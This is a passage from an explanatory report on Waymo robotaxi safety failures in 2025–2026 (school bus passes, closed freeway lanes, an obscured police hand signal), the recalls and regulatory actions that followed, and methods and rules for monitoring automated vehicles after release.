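The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the six Atlanta cases from May onwards, so at least one seems to have happened before the release. The agent's wrong answer on 12 January was another cause, and changing the priority rule could not correct it. Vehicles can therefore make the same visible mistake for several reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others.

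Austin's school district had documented 19 cases by early December. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, noted in a message to Waymo that the district had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Koopman reports that Waymo refused. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the district counted a 20th case after Waymo said it had fixed the fault.

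NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents. In its recall filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the two school districts had counted 26 illegal passes by 5 December. Some of those passes may have had other causes, but a pass also leads to a citation only if someone sees it and acts on it. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. An assessor would need the number of encounters with stopped buses and the number of illegal passes, before and after the fix.

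### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo vehicles also entered closed freeway lanes again after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first recall, of 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. In April, Waymo vehicles had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company introduced measures to improve the vehicles' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

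A passenger told CBS San Francisco that a Waymo sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The filing attributes the May events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These two causes need different fixes. If the detector missed the cones, engineers need more training images or better sensors. If it detected them but the planner gave higher priority to avoiding another hazard, more images would not help.

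Waymo changed both. It also made its vehicles slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, a response to uncertainty like those described earlier. It gave remote assistants more ways to help a vehicle that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Vehicles entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo adjusted the ODD to keep its vehicles away from such lanes, but three more entered a construction zone on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filings. There were no collisions or injuries in these 11 cases.

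California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited repeated entries into active construction zones, which had continued after Waymo's earlier corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also cited a vehicle that tried to pass Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A video of the incident had spread widely on social media, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

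Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the United States and, on 19 November, filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the permanent fix when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### A police officer's hidden signal

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the collision on 8 May 2026 that revealed this problem. A police officer signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it did, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the vehicle drove on and collided with a car that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

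Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* contains a federal report of what is probably the same collision, which happened in Austin at 8 miles an hour, with no reported injuries.

The software had recognised the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a similar weakness, because it discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. In both cases, a measure that considers each image separately could miss the problem. After the officer disappeared from view, the software may have been able to describe each image of the intersection with high confidence.

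Waymo distributed the update between mid-September and 6 November, finishing almost six months after the collision. Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault. To find similar cases without collisions, engineers could search recordings for vehicles that stopped for a hand signal and then moved off without a new signal.

### Finding causes with software and people

Software can do some of this searching. Waymo's Critic model, for example, searches fleet data for poor driving. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could let an engineer search for "vehicle passes a stopped school bus" without first training a special detector.

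Overall accuracy can be misleading for such a model because failures are rare. Suppose a million recordings include 100 illegal passes. A model that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other recordings is right 99 per cent of the time. But it flags about 10,100 recordings, and fewer than one in a hundred of those shows an illegal pass. At one minute each, people would need about 168 hours to check them. They would also have to check a random sample of the recordings the model did not flag, to estimate how many illegal passes it missed.

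Explaining a failure is harder than finding it. A video from Atlanta could show a vehicle slowing down and then passing a bus, but not that the software had decided it was in the way. A model that has only the video might give a plausible but wrong explanation, such as a failure to detect the stop arm, and lead engineers to collect images they do not need. The software's internal records contain better evidence. Engineers can test an explanation by replaying the scene with only the suspected cause changed.

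People still have some decisions to make after the cause is clear. In the school bus case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to install the fix outside the normal release schedule. Its Safety Board later decided on the recall after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Software could calculate that rate for both Waymo and human drivers, but people have to decide whether matching human drivers is good enough. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Koopman also asks when a company should stop driving while it looks for a fix, and whether people outside the company should have a say.

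### Rules for monitoring after release

ISO 21448 requires field monitoring, but safety standards leave much of the method to manufacturers, and one of them, UL 4600, is voluntary. According to Hoss and colleagues, the early version of ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 21448, covered driver assistance only up to SAE Level 2 and stated that it was probably insufficient for higher levels.

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously and report on it after release, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, and vehicles must store safety-relevant data. A recorder that starts only when an uncertainty score is high could miss errors made when the score is low, which are the errors investigators most need to examine.

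Countries adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, while WAM reported in June that they would enter into force in about a month. The two agreements may account for the different dates.

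China is also preparing a mandatory national standard based on the UN rules, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reported that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June.

In the United States, NHTSA does not approve automated driving systems before release, so oversight depends heavily on what happens afterwards. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even if it has already installed a fix. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier case in which Waymo updated every vehicle months before the recall. The fault had caused at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and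 similar barriers.

A company that updates its fleet over the air can report within weeks that every vehicle has the new software. Waymo began installing the update for the June 2026 recall on 16 June and had finished by 29 June, according to its filing with NHTSA. The school bus and freeway cases show that regulators also need to know how often the failure still happens after the update.

California can respond more directly. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations, and police can cite companies for their vehicles' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The freeway order has no end date. Waymo must show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department decides whether they may return.
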